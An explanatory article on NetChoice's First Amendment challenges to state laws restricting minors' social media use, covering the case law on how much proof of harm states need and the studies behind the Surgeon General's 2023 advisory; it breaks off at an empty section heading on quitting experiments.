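# NetChoice lawsuits over state social media laws and the disputed evidence of harm to minors

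## What are the NetChoice lawsuits, and where do they stand?

The NetChoice lawsuits are challenges in US federal courts to state laws that limit or set conditions on minors' use of social media. NetChoice is a trade association of internet companies whose members include Meta, Google, Snap, X, Pinterest and Reddit. It argues that the laws violate the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The states answer that social media harms young people's mental health, and they rely on a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General, published studies and sworn statements from experts. Much of the litigation concerns how good that evidence has to be.

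Nearly 20 states have passed laws on children's privacy and safety online since 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026), which describes NetChoice as the main driver of the litigation. NetChoice mostly won for the first few years, as trial judges in Ohio, Utah, Georgia and elsewhere blocked state laws. But federal appeals courts ruled for Ohio in June 2026 and for Florida and Georgia in October 2026. Many other laws remain blocked.

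### Who sues, and when

NetChoice sues the state's attorney general because that official would enforce the law. In Nebraska, for instance, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and individuals can sue for damages. A large platform could owe a huge sum before a court decided whether the law was valid. NetChoice therefore usually brings a pre-enforcement challenge, which asks a court to rule before the state has penalised anyone.

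Courts can have little time to rule before a law takes effect. Nebraska's law was due to take effect on July 1, 2026. NetChoice (2026) filed its complaint on May 14, comparing the law to earlier alarms over movies, rock music and video games. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska issued its decision in *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026) on June 27, four days before the law's effective date.

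On its page about the Ohio case, NetChoice mostly gives reasons that concern users. It says that age checks force people to hand over sensitive data before they can speak or read online, that criminals will target the stored data, and that families should decide how their own children use the internet. The companies also have their own interests. In the Nebraska case, the neighbourhood network Nextdoor told the court that age verification would deter a significant number of prospective users.

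States often object that NetChoice cannot assert those users' rights. An association can sue on behalf of its members if some of them could sue for themselves, but a plaintiff ordinarily cannot assert the rights of people who are not in the case. The exception is third-party standing, which courts have granted to sellers on behalf of their customers. The Nebraska court did not decide whether that exception covers platforms and their users. It let NetChoice challenge the law as a whole because some of its members faced penalties themselves.

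Other plaintiffs have also sued over state online safety laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, joined NetChoice in suing Florida. It also challenged Texas's separate app-store law, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback*. In Utah, minors, adults and a youth-led organisation filed their own suit alongside the one that produced *NetChoice v. Reyes* (2024).

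### What the laws require

The most common type is the parental-consent law, which bars platforms from giving minors accounts unless a parent agrees. These laws usually involve age verification, since a platform must know which users are minors before it can ask their parents. Georgia's SB 351, a typical example, requires platforms to verify the ages of all their users, obtain parental consent for those under 16, and limit the personal data they use to show those minors advertisements, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026).

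Florida went further, banning accounts for children under 14 and requiring a parent's consent for those aged 14 and 15, according to *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law* (White, 2026). The ban applies only to platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one feature the state considers addictive.

Virginia's SB 854 instead sets a daily limit on minors' access to social media (DLA Piper, *Virginia's social media time-limit law for minors blocked*, 2026). Under the statute, the limit is one hour per service unless a parent changes it.

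A fourth type of law restricts personalised feeds, in which a platform selects posts using what it knows about the user. California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" and from sending them notifications at night or during school, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026).

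Design duties are broader. An Arkansas law forbids any design, algorithm or feature that a platform knows, or should know, causes a user to buy illegal drugs, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. The law doesn't specify which features cause these harms, so each company has to work that out.

The last type is the health warning, a form of compelled disclosure, which is a legal duty to publish a statement or information. A Minnesota law requires platforms to show mental-health warning labels to every user, including adults (Grande, *Tech Group Aims To Halt Minn. Social Media Warning Mandate*, 2026). Colorado's version requires platforms to tell minors about the health effects of using social media (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*, 2025).

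A statute can belong to more than one type, and a court can block only some of its provisions. Nebraska's law requires age verification and parental consent, and it also requires platforms to let parents read a minor's posts and messages. The court blocked the consent and age-verification provisions but not the monitoring provision.

### The path of a case

The Ohio case has gone through nearly every stage. NetChoice filed its complaint on January 5, 2024, and three days later the judge issued a temporary restraining order, a brief hold while he considered the matter. On February 12 he granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement of a law while the case goes on.

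A judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weighs four factors: whether the plaintiff is likely to win the case, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would do to the other side, and the public interest. In First Amendment cases, the first factor often decides the outcome, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska noted. The evidence at this stage is mostly documents and declarations, which are sworn written statements from witnesses who usually haven't been cross-examined.

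In May 2024 both sides in the Ohio case asked for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, available when there is no genuine dispute over the facts that matter. The judge ruled for NetChoice on April 16, 2025 and made the block permanent. Ohio appealed to the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, and on June 18, 2026 a divided panel vacated the injunction, cancelling the block.

Even then Ohio could not enforce its law. An appeals court's ruling takes effect when the court issues its mandate, and the Sixth Circuit suspended the mandate in its August 17 order in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) so that NetChoice could ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. In late October, MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) described the petition as still to come.

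A stay can also help the state by letting it enforce a law that may be unconstitutional. In Mississippi, a trial judge blocked a parental-consent law, an appeals court stayed the injunction, and in August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to intervene. Kavanaugh (2025), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch*, agreed because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it, although he thought it would probably win on the First Amendment question.

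NetChoice has brought some of the appeals itself. In June 2025, a Tennessee judge refused to block that state's parental-consent law. The Sixth Circuit revived NetChoice's request to block it in late August 2026, as MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026) reported. The same appeals court had ruled for Ohio ten weeks earlier.

Legislatures can also try again after losing in court, as Arkansas did. The state lost its first age-verification law on March 31, 2025, in a ruling that *Constitutional Barriers to Social Media Regulation* (Wham, 2025), a post on an industry group's blog, called a landmark. Arkansas passed another law, which a federal court blocked in April 2026, according to Law360's *NetChoice v. Griffin et al*.

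### Facial challenges and the *Moody* comparison

A company can challenge a law as applied, arguing that the state may not enforce it against particular speech or a particular service. NetChoice usually brings a facial challenge instead, which claims that the law is invalid as a whole. A win can block the law for everyone, but the burden of proof is heavy. Outside free-speech cases, a facial challenger usually has to show that the law is invalid in every application. In First Amendment cases, the challenger has to show only that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its lawful ones.

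The Supreme Court explained how to make that comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate users' posts. A court must first determine which companies, services, and activities the law covers. It must then decide which of the law's applications violate the First Amendment and compare them with the rest. The Court gave no number or ratio at which a law fails, so the second step requires judgment, but a judge cannot begin it without the facts from the first.

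Those facts can be hard to assemble. The Court observed that Facebook's curated News Feed might be an expressive product while its direct messages might not be, so one law could raise different questions for two parts of the same website. It found that the parties and lower courts had focused on the laws' most familiar applications and neglected the others, and it sent both cases back.

*Moody* helped NetChoice because the Court recognised that platforms make protected expressive choices when they decide which posts to show and in what order. But the decision also gave states a defence that does not depend on evidence about children's health, because they can argue that NetChoice never supplied the material for the comparison. The Nebraska court thought NetChoice had supplied enough, while the Eleventh Circuit, ruling on Georgia's law in October 2026, thought it had not.

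### Levels of scrutiny

If a law burdens protected speech, the test a court applies depends mainly on whether the law is content-based, meaning it applies to speech because of its subject or message. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and bars the state from burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Both tests examine narrow tailoring, the fit between a law and its aim. Strict scrutiny demands a much closer fit, and leaving too much of the harm untouched also counts against the law.

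In these cases, the dispute over whether a law is content-based often centers on how it defines "social media platform". Virginia's definition exempts services that consist mainly of news, sports, entertainment or online shopping. The trial judge held that such exemptions distinguish speech by subject, and she applied strict scrutiny. A law that simply covers sites where users interact socially is harder to classify. A Utah judge treated such a definition as content-based, but in 2025 the Eleventh Circuit concluded that a similar Florida definition described a form of expression rather than a particular subject. The Congressional Research Service considers the question unsettled.

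The level of scrutiny a court applies matters a great deal, but it does not decide every case. The trial judge in Florida applied the more lenient intermediate scrutiny and still blocked the state's law, calling its restrictions "an extraordinarily blunt instrument". The Eleventh Circuit applied the same test and found the law likely valid. One of the two Sixth Circuit judges who sided with Ohio applied strict scrutiny and concluded that the state's law survived.

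### The state of the cases

These were the latest reported rulings in fifteen states as of late October 2026.

| State | Type of law | Latest ruling | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Design duties; age verification | Trial court blocked both laws | Dec. 2025; Apr. 2026 | Law360 |
| California | Personalised feeds | Ninth Circuit rejected part of the challenge | 2025 | Congressional Research Service |
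| California | Design duties | Ninth Circuit found limits on using children's data likely too vague | By Aug. 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| Colorado | Health warning | Preliminary injunction | Nov. 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Florida | Account ban | Eleventh Circuit overturned injunction | Oct. 14, 2026 | White |
| Georgia | Parental consent | Eleventh Circuit ruled for the state | Oct. 15, 2026 | Reason |
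| Louisiana | Parental consent | Permanent injunction for certain NetChoice members; state appealed | 2025 | U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska |
| Maryland | Design duties | Current status unconfirmed | n/a | n/a |
| Minnesota | Health warning | No ruling reported; suit filed Apr. 2026 | n/a | Grande |
| Mississippi | Parental consent | Supreme Court left the law enforceable during the appeal | Aug. 14, 2025 | Kavanaugh |
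| Nebraska | Parental consent | Consent and age checks blocked, parental monitoring allowed; both sides appealed | June 27, 2026 | U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska |
| Ohio | Parental consent | Sixth Circuit vacated injunction, then stayed its own mandate | June 18 and Aug. 17, 2026 | Sixth Circuit |
| Tennessee | Parental consent | Sixth Circuit vacated the refusal to block the law | Late Aug. 2026 | MediaPost |
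| Texas | Content filtering | Fifth Circuit kept the filtering duty blocked | By Aug. 2026 | Congressional Research Service |
| Utah | Design duties and age checks | Preliminary injunction | Sept. 2024 | *NetChoice v. Reyes* |
| Virginia | Time limit | Preliminary injunction | Feb. 27, 2026 | DLA Piper |

The wins and losses in this table are a poor guide to what the courts think of the evidence. The Fifth Circuit kept Texas's filtering duty blocked because federal law overrides it, and did not decide the First Amendment question. In its two October rulings, the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's law likely constitutional, but in Georgia's case it found only that NetChoice hadn't shown enough to support a facial challenge, which leaves open whether a better-prepared one would succeed.

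An appeals court's decisions bind only the trial courts in its own region. Federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama must follow the Eleventh Circuit's reasoning, while a judge in Virginia or Colorado may find it persuasive or ignore it. Arkansas and Nebraska are both in the Eighth Circuit. In October 2026, Nebraska was urging that court to lift the block on its law. The state argued that nobody has a First Amendment right to communicate with children without their parents' consent, according to MediaPost's *Nebraska Battles Tech Industry Over Social Media Restrictions* (2026).

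## How much proof of harm does the First Amendment require?

If Nebraska is right that nobody has a First Amendment right to communicate with children without their parents' consent, states don't need to prove that social media harms anyone. Justice Clarence Thomas took a similar view in his dissent in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about violent video games. The majority answered that it knew of no case supporting him. It held that minors have significant free-speech rights, so a state must justify restricting what they can say or see.

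Courts have two lines of authority on how much evidence of harm a state needs. NetChoice relies on *Brown*, where the Court found California's studies too weak. The two *Turner Broadcasting* decisions of 1994 and 1997, where the Court deferred to Congress's prediction of harm, are more helpful to the states. Which line applies depends largely on the level of scrutiny, which is one reason the parties argue so much about whether a law is content-based.

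### *Brown* and the demand for causation

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. Industry groups challenged the ban before the state could enforce it, and the Supreme Court struck it down. Because the law singled out games for their content, the Court applied strict scrutiny. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, said the state had to identify an "actual problem" and that restricting speech had to be actually necessary to solve it.

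California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors. It argued that it didn't have to, because a legislature may make a predictive judgment, meaning a forecast of a harm or of a law's effect. The state cited *Turner* as authority for basing that judgment on conflicting psychological studies. Scalia replied that *Turner* applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. California's burden was much higher, he wrote, and because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous proof was not enough.

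Most of the research came from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few others, and nearly all of it was correlational, so it did not establish that violent games made children aggressive. If aggressive children tend to choose violent games, researchers will find a correlation even if the games don't affect them. Scalia added that most of the studies had significant flaws that their defenders admitted, and that every court to consider the studies had rejected them.

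Scalia also thought the measured effects were trivial. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Other children felt more aggressive or made louder noises in the few minutes after playing a violent game than children who had played a nonviolent one. Comparisons like these come closer to showing causation, but he did not regard preventing such effects as a compelling interest.

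The last problem with the evidence was that other media had the same effects. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of television violence. Researchers had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog* or merely looked at a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these. The Court called the law "wildly underinclusive" and said that this alone was enough to defeat it. Under *Brown*, a state therefore also has to show that the medium it restricts is more harmful than the ones it leaves alone, or explain why it left them alone.

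The Court separately considered whether a law was necessary. The games industry already had a voluntary rating system, which stores used to keep adult games from children. A federal report found that about 20 percent of children under 17 could still buy games rated for players 17 and over. The Court considered that gap too small to justify a law, reasoning that the government has no compelling interest in each additional percentage point of compliance.

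Lawyers still disagree about whether *Brown* created a causation test. Scalia used the words "direct causal link" when describing California's concession and never stated them as a rule. But he added that proof of causation "would at least be a beginning", which suggests that he thought it necessary and perhaps not sufficient. *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, a law review article, treats the link as a requirement and notes that the Court had never used the phrase in a free-speech case before. A year after *Brown*, in *United States v. Alvarez*, the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and four justices wrote that there must be a direct causal link between a restriction and the injury it is meant to prevent. Because four votes are not a majority, a state can still argue that the Court has never adopted the test.

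The decision also had critics on the Court. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid because its terms were too imprecise. But he warned against dismissing too quickly legislators' judgment about a new technology whose effects might take time to appear. Scalia answered that the studies were about that technology and had still failed to prove harm. Justice Stephen Breyer compiled his own list of research and would have upheld the law, although he conceded that he could not say which side's studies were right. Scalia thought that concession meant the state had lost. Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, writing about the use of social science in such cases, suggest that the majority may have required too much proof.

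### *Turner* and deference to legislatures

The *Turner* cases concerned a 1992 federal law that required most cable systems to carry local broadcast stations. Larger systems had to set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations. Congress feared that cable operators would otherwise drop local stations, which competed with them for advertising. The stations would then lose viewers and revenue, and the roughly 40 percent of households without cable would be left with worse free television. The law applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, so the Court treated it as content-neutral and used intermediate scrutiny.

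In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law will relieve them in a direct and material way. Only three other justices joined that part of his opinion. He added that courts owe substantial deference to Congress's predictive judgments, because legislators often have to act before complete evidence exists and Congress is better equipped than judges to collect and assess large amounts of data. A court should therefore check that Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not weigh the evidence afresh.

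Even so, the government did not win in 1994, and the Court sent the case back for more fact-finding. The government had argued that cable systems would drop many stations and that the dropped stations would then decline or fail. For the first claim it had a 1988 survey in which about 20 percent of cable systems reported dropping or refusing a local station at least once, but the survey did not show how long the stations stayed off cable. The government had little evidence for the second claim, and none that any dropped station had gone bankrupt, given up its licence or suffered a serious loss of revenue. Kennedy also wanted to know how much cable programming the law would displace.

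Eighteen months of work produced tens of thousands of pages of evidence, including the cable industry's own studies, which indicated that broadcasters could not afford to be off cable for long. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The number of broadcast stations and their advertising revenue had kept growing while no such law was in force, and the majority accepted that this evidence could support the opposite conclusion. But it held that Congress's conclusion had to be reasonable and supported by substantial evidence, not objectively correct.

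The new record also let the Court measure the burden on speech. The law had given broadcasters 5,880 cable channels, and most of those stations would have lost their places without it. The burden was therefore about the same size as the benefit. The cable companies proposed several milder alternatives, but the Court would not strike down a content-neutral law just because another solution was marginally less intrusive.

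A state that cites *Turner* has to deal with the 1994 decision as well as the 1997 one. Congress held three years of hearings before passing the cable law, and four justices still found the proof incomplete in 1994. Much of Kennedy's reasoning was also specific to Congress and its capacity to gather evidence about national industries, so a state legislature that held a few hearings might have a weaker claim to deference. *Brown* did not settle that point, because Scalia rejected California's reliance on *Turner* on the ground that strict scrutiny applied.

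### A harm that had not happened yet

In January 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Turner* to a harm that nobody had shown to have occurred. *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* concerned a federal law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The government said that China could use ByteDance to obtain data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and could then track federal employees, compile material for blackmail and spy on companies.

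TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected, but argued that China was unlikely to demand it. The Court upheld the law anyway, reasoning that Congress could reasonably infer that China might demand the data even if it never had. The evidence for that inference was about what China could do. The app gathered extensive personal information, and Chinese law required ByteDance to assist with intelligence work and gave the government the power to access the company's private data.

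The TikTok decision gives states an argument, though a limited one, that if Congress could act on a forecast about data that China might never have taken, a legislature should be able to act on years of research about teenagers. The Court said it was giving substantial respect to the government's judgment on national security and foreign policy, a point the ABA Journal also stressed in its account of the ruling. A state health law has no similar claim to special respect. The justices also decided the case a week after hearing argument and described their analysis as narrowly focused. The government's concern about data had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok, whereas some of the alleged harms to teenagers come from the posts they see.

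Researchers could not have run a study of what the Chinese government would do, but they can study teenagers who already use social media. A judge may therefore be less willing to excuse a state for lacking direct evidence of harm.

### What *Paxton* changed

On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, upholding a Texas law that requires certain websites with sexually explicit material to verify their users' ages. In 2004, the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on similar material. The trial judge blocked the Texas law partly because he saw more effective and less restrictive ways to protect children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. An appeals court then applied rational-basis review, the most lenient test. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny.

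Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, started from the rule that minors have no First Amendment right to material that is obscene for them. He reasoned that a state may therefore keep it from them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do that. Adults do have a right to much of this material, but Thomas considered the burden that Texas' age-verification law placed on that right incidental, because adults could still see the material after proving their age. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law impeded adults' access to protected speech because of its content, and that ordinary doctrine called for strict scrutiny (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

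*Paxton* did little to change how states prove harm, because they already needed little proof to restrict minors' access to material that is obscene for minors. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld a ban on selling such material to minors because the legislature's belief that it was harmful "was not irrational". Scalia explained in *Brown* that this low standard did not help California because the First Amendment protected violent games, whereas the material in *Ginsberg* was obscene for minors and so had no First Amendment protection as to them.

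The dispute now is whether *Paxton* helps states that want age checks on ordinary social media. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* that the ruling may open the way to more age-verification laws. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), an article in a Cato Institute law review, says the ruling departs from existing doctrine and should not serve as a roadmap. The free-speech group FIRE objected in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the Court had introduced a new category of "partially protected speech".

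Thomas's argument in *Paxton* began with material that minors have no right to see. Most of what they see on Instagram or YouTube is not obscene for them, so a law that keeps them off those services takes away speech they have a right to. A state can argue that showing identification is the same modest burden for an adult on any website, but courts have so far often treated the difference in material as important. Seven weeks after that decision, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that Mississippi's parental-consent law was probably unconstitutional. In 2026, a trial judge in Virginia and two of the three judges in the Ohio appeal applied strict scrutiny.

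### Who has to prove what

Under both strict and intermediate scrutiny, the state must justify its law. Under rational-basis review, the challenger must instead rule out every plausible reason for the law. Ohio asked for that test, arguing that its statute regulated contracts with children, not speech. Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the Sixth Circuit's lead opinion, refused to apply it because the law still burdened some protected speech.

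NetChoice, too, has to establish what the law covers when it brings a facial challenge, and it has to show that it is likely to win to get a preliminary injunction. But the state still has to produce evidence early. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court held that because the government would have to justify the challenged law at trial, the challengers counted as likely to win unless the government showed that their proposed alternatives would be less effective than the law.

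Conflicting evidence has a different effect at summary judgment, which a court cannot grant when there is a genuine dispute over important facts. In *Turner* in 1994, the government lost a summary judgment it had already won because of gaps in the evidence. Clay cited the same passage from *Turner* in Ohio's favour, reasoning that NetChoice's attacks on the state's evidence would at most create a factual dispute, which would weigh against granting NetChoice judgment. That is hard to reconcile with Scalia's statement that the state bears the risk of uncertainty, which implies that the state should lose if no study can resolve the dispute.

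### One set of studies under each test

Suppose a state requires parental consent for social media users under 16 and defends the law with a survey of 10,000 teenagers, in which 15 percent of heavy users and 10 percent of light users report symptoms of depression. Researchers questioned each teenager only once, so the survey can't show whether the depression or the heavy use came first. Some teenagers may use social media more because they are depressed. If that explains four points of the five-point gap, social media might account for the remaining one, but if it explains all five, social media accounts for none of the gap.

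Under *Brown*, the state would probably lose. The survey results could occur even if social media had no effect, and the state bears the risk of that uncertainty. Depression is far more serious than making loud noises after a game, but the state would still have to show that social media causes it. Experiments would be better evidence, as would natural experiments, which estimate a causal effect using an accident of timing or place, such as a staggered product launch. The state would then have to show that the effect was more than tiny. If heavy television viewers had the same five-point gap, it would also have to explain why it had restricted only social media. It would also need evidence that parental consent was necessary to reduce the harm. The Court has never said how many studies or how large an effect would be enough.

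Some judges require less proof of harm, even under strict scrutiny. Clay accepted research that identified a "potentially significant connection" between social media and serious harms, because he considered Ohio's evidence stronger than California's. *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) objects that this skipped *Brown*'s causation test. Under Clay's approach, the imaginary survey might be enough, especially if public-health officials had endorsed its conclusion.

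Under *Turner*, the state has a much better chance. It still carries the burden, but it only has to show that a reasonable legislature could infer from substantial evidence that heavy use contributes to depression. A rival study that found no effect would not defeat the law, just as the broadcasters' growing revenue did not defeat the cable law. A careful judge might still find evidence of harm missing, as Kennedy did in 1994. The survey before him showed that cable systems dropped stations but not that the stations suffered, and this one shows that heavy users are more often depressed but not that heavy use caused their depression. A study that followed teenagers over time could help supply the missing evidence, and so could a platform's internal research, much as the cable industry's documents did.

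The state would also need to show how much speech its law restricts. In *Turner* the Court could measure this by counting channels, but here the state would have to estimate how many teenagers would lose access because a parent refused or never responded, and how many adults would stay away to avoid an age check. It would not have to prove that parental consent was the least restrictive option.

*TikTok* would matter most if the state had no survey and was acting on a forecast, such as one about a new feature that teenagers had barely begun to use. The state could then point to how the feature works and what the company can do with it. It would be asking a court to apply a degree of deference to children's health that the justices tied to national security.

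If the law covered only websites with sexual material that is obscene for minors, the survey would hardly matter. Courts would apply the level of scrutiny from *Paxton*, and under *Ginsberg* the legislature would need only a rational basis for believing that the material harms children. The state would still have to show that its age checks did not burden substantially more adult speech than necessary.

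## What do the Surgeon General's advisory and the studies show?

States defending these laws cite the U.S. Surgeon General's advisory *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023) more than any other exhibit. It summarises dozens of studies, some of which also appear in the cases on their own. The best-known studies of teenagers cannot show what caused the teenagers' symptoms. The studies that come closest to showing causation mostly involved college students and older adults, whom the state laws do not aim to protect.

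### The Surgeon General's advisory

The Surgeon General is the US government's leading spokesperson on public health. An advisory is a public statement that draws attention to an urgent health problem and recommends what to do about it. Companies don't have to follow it. Vivek Murthy, then Surgeon General, issued this one in May 2023. His office searched for published research and asked experts to suggest more. It gave priority to reviews that combine many studies and did not try to cover everything.

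Murthy warned of "ample indicators" that social media can pose a profound risk to young people's mental health. Up to 95 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used social media, and more than a third said they used it almost constantly. Nearly 40 percent of children aged 8 to 12 also used it, although most platforms set a minimum age of 13.

The Surgeon General described two main dangers. One is what children encounter, such as posts about self-harm, images that make them dislike their bodies, bullying, and adults who want to exploit them. The other is excessive use, which can make them lose sleep and is encouraged by features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications. The distinction matters in court because a law aimed at what children see is more likely to count as content-based than one aimed at how long they scroll.

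The U.S. Surgeon General also wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to decide whether social media was "sufficiently safe" for children. That is a precautionary standard, like the one that requires a drug maker to show a new drug is safe before selling it. Under the First Amendment, the burden is on the state, and a lack of proof that social media is safe does not prove that it is dangerous.

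Murthy acknowledged that most earlier research was correlational, focused on young adults or adults, and produced a range of results. He also acknowledged that the relationship might run in both directions. He listed several unanswered questions, including which content does the most harm, which design features matter and for whom, and which policies protect children. Both sides can therefore quote him. The Sixth Circuit's lead opinion in the Ohio case drew heavily on the advisory but conceded that much of the available evidence establishes only correlation.

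### Two large studies of teenagers

The most quoted number in the advisory comes from a 2019 study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 by Kira Riehm and colleagues. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health outcomes, including symptoms of depression and anxiety, compared with those who used none. In this cohort study, the researchers questioned the same adolescents more than once and adjusted for their mental health at the start. That makes it less likely that the heavy users simply had worse mental health to begin with, but other differences between them and the rest could still explain the result.

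The other large study, *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Kelly, Zilanawala and colleagues, 2018), analysed questionnaires from 10,904 14-year-olds in the United Kingdom. Compared with those who spent one to three hours a day on social media, girls who spent three to five hours had depressive-symptom scores 26 percent higher, and boys 21 percent higher. At five hours or more, the gaps were 50 percent for girls and 35 percent for boys. These are differences in average questionnaire scores, so they do not mean that 50 percent more girls had depression.

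Kelly and colleagues also looked for explanations. Heavier users reported more online harassment, worse sleep, lower self-esteem and more dissatisfaction with their bodies, and teenagers who reported those problems had higher depression scores. Murthy wrote that greater use "predicted" these problems, but the teenagers answered all the questions at the same age, so their answers don't show which came first. For example, a girl might have been on her phone at night because she couldn't sleep.

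Researchers have since followed the same British children to age 17. Those who used social media more at 14 did not show a greater worsening in depressive symptoms or self-harm over the next three years. That counts against a lasting effect of time spent on social media, although a three-year gap could miss effects that come and go within months. Hours are also a crude measure, since one teenager can spend an evening chatting with friends while another spends it reading insults on the same app.

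Both studies relied on teenagers' own estimates of their use, which can be wrong. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a 2025 analysis of American adolescents, compared such estimates with data from an app that logged their phone use. It reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically differ from the average. Teenagers whose logged use was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher on problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. The figure was 0.12 when based on the teenagers' estimates for roughly the same weeks, but 0.06 when based on their estimates for the past year, so self-reports do not always exaggerate the link. All three associations are small, and none shows whether the phone use or the problems came first.

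### How a doubled risk can arise without causation

Suppose researchers compare 1,000 teenagers who use social media heavily with 1,000 who use it lightly, and suppose that social media doesn't affect mood but bullying at school does. Of the bullied teenagers, 30 percent become depressed, compared with 5 percent of the others. Bullied teenagers also spend more time online, perhaps because they have fewer friends to see in person.

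| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied at school | 400 | 100 |
| Not bullied | 600 | 900 |
| Depressed, among the bullied (30%) | 120 | 30 |
| Depressed, among the others (5%) | 30 | 45 |
| Total depressed | 150 | 75 |

If bullying fully explained why heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, taking away their phones would not help any of them. Researchers who had asked about bullying could compare bullied heavy users with bullied light users, and the gap would disappear. But researchers can adjust only for what they measured. Adjusting for mental health at the start, as Riehm and colleagues did, would not help if the bullying began after the first interview.

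Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If the bullying took place on social media, it would be part of the harm, and a researcher who adjusted for it could wrongly conclude that social media was harmless.

A natural experiment avoids much of this problem by using a change that the teenagers did not choose. Suppose a platform opens to one school in January and to another a year later. During that year, the number of depressed students per 1,000 rises from 100 to 130 at the first school and from 80 to 90 at the second. The second school's increase of 10 is an estimate of how much the first school's number would have risen without the platform. Researchers can attribute the remaining 20 extra cases per 1,000 at the first school to the platform.

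Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The first school's higher initial levels of depression and bullying don't bias the comparison, as long as bullying did not also grow faster there. The method assumes that depression would have risen by the same amount at both schools without the platform. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether depression was changing by similar amounts at both schools before the platform arrived.

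### Facebook's spread across colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other US colleges in stages, until anyone could join in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched the dates it arrived at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. The main analysis used 359,827 responses.

After Facebook arrived, students' scores on an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 percent of the effect that other researchers have found for losing a job. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that the share of students with depression rose by about two percentage points, from 25 percent, and the share with an anxiety disorder by about two points, from 16 percent. Murthy reported these as increases of 9 and 12 percent, which are relative to the starting levels, so the 9 percent means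 about two more depressed students in every hundred, not nine. The researchers used students' survey answers to predict who would meet the threshold on a standard questionnaire, and did not diagnose anyone.

Several checks support a causal reading. Before Facebook arrived, mental health was not diverging between the colleges that got it earlier and those that got it later. The effect also appeared among students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, and it grew with exposure. It was larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, which fits the researchers' explanation that Facebook led students to compare their social lives unfavourably with other people's. States cite eating disorders among the harms, but the estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero.

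The participants were college students, and Braghieri and colleagues said that others would have to test whether the effect holds for different groups. Murthy argued that if college students suffered effects of this size, younger people at a more vulnerable stage of development might be at risk too. That inference is reasonable, but the researchers did not test it. Facebook has also changed. It had no news feed in the years studied, let alone the recommendation algorithms that several state laws target, so data from 2005 cannot show whether today's version is more or less harmful.

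The study also led to two estimates that sound much larger. Murthy repeated a co-author's estimate that Facebook may have contributed to more than 300,000 new cases of depression among US college students. In the paper, the researchers calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. The 24 percent figure assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years and did not build up over time, which the researchers called strong assumptions.

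### Experiments in which people quit

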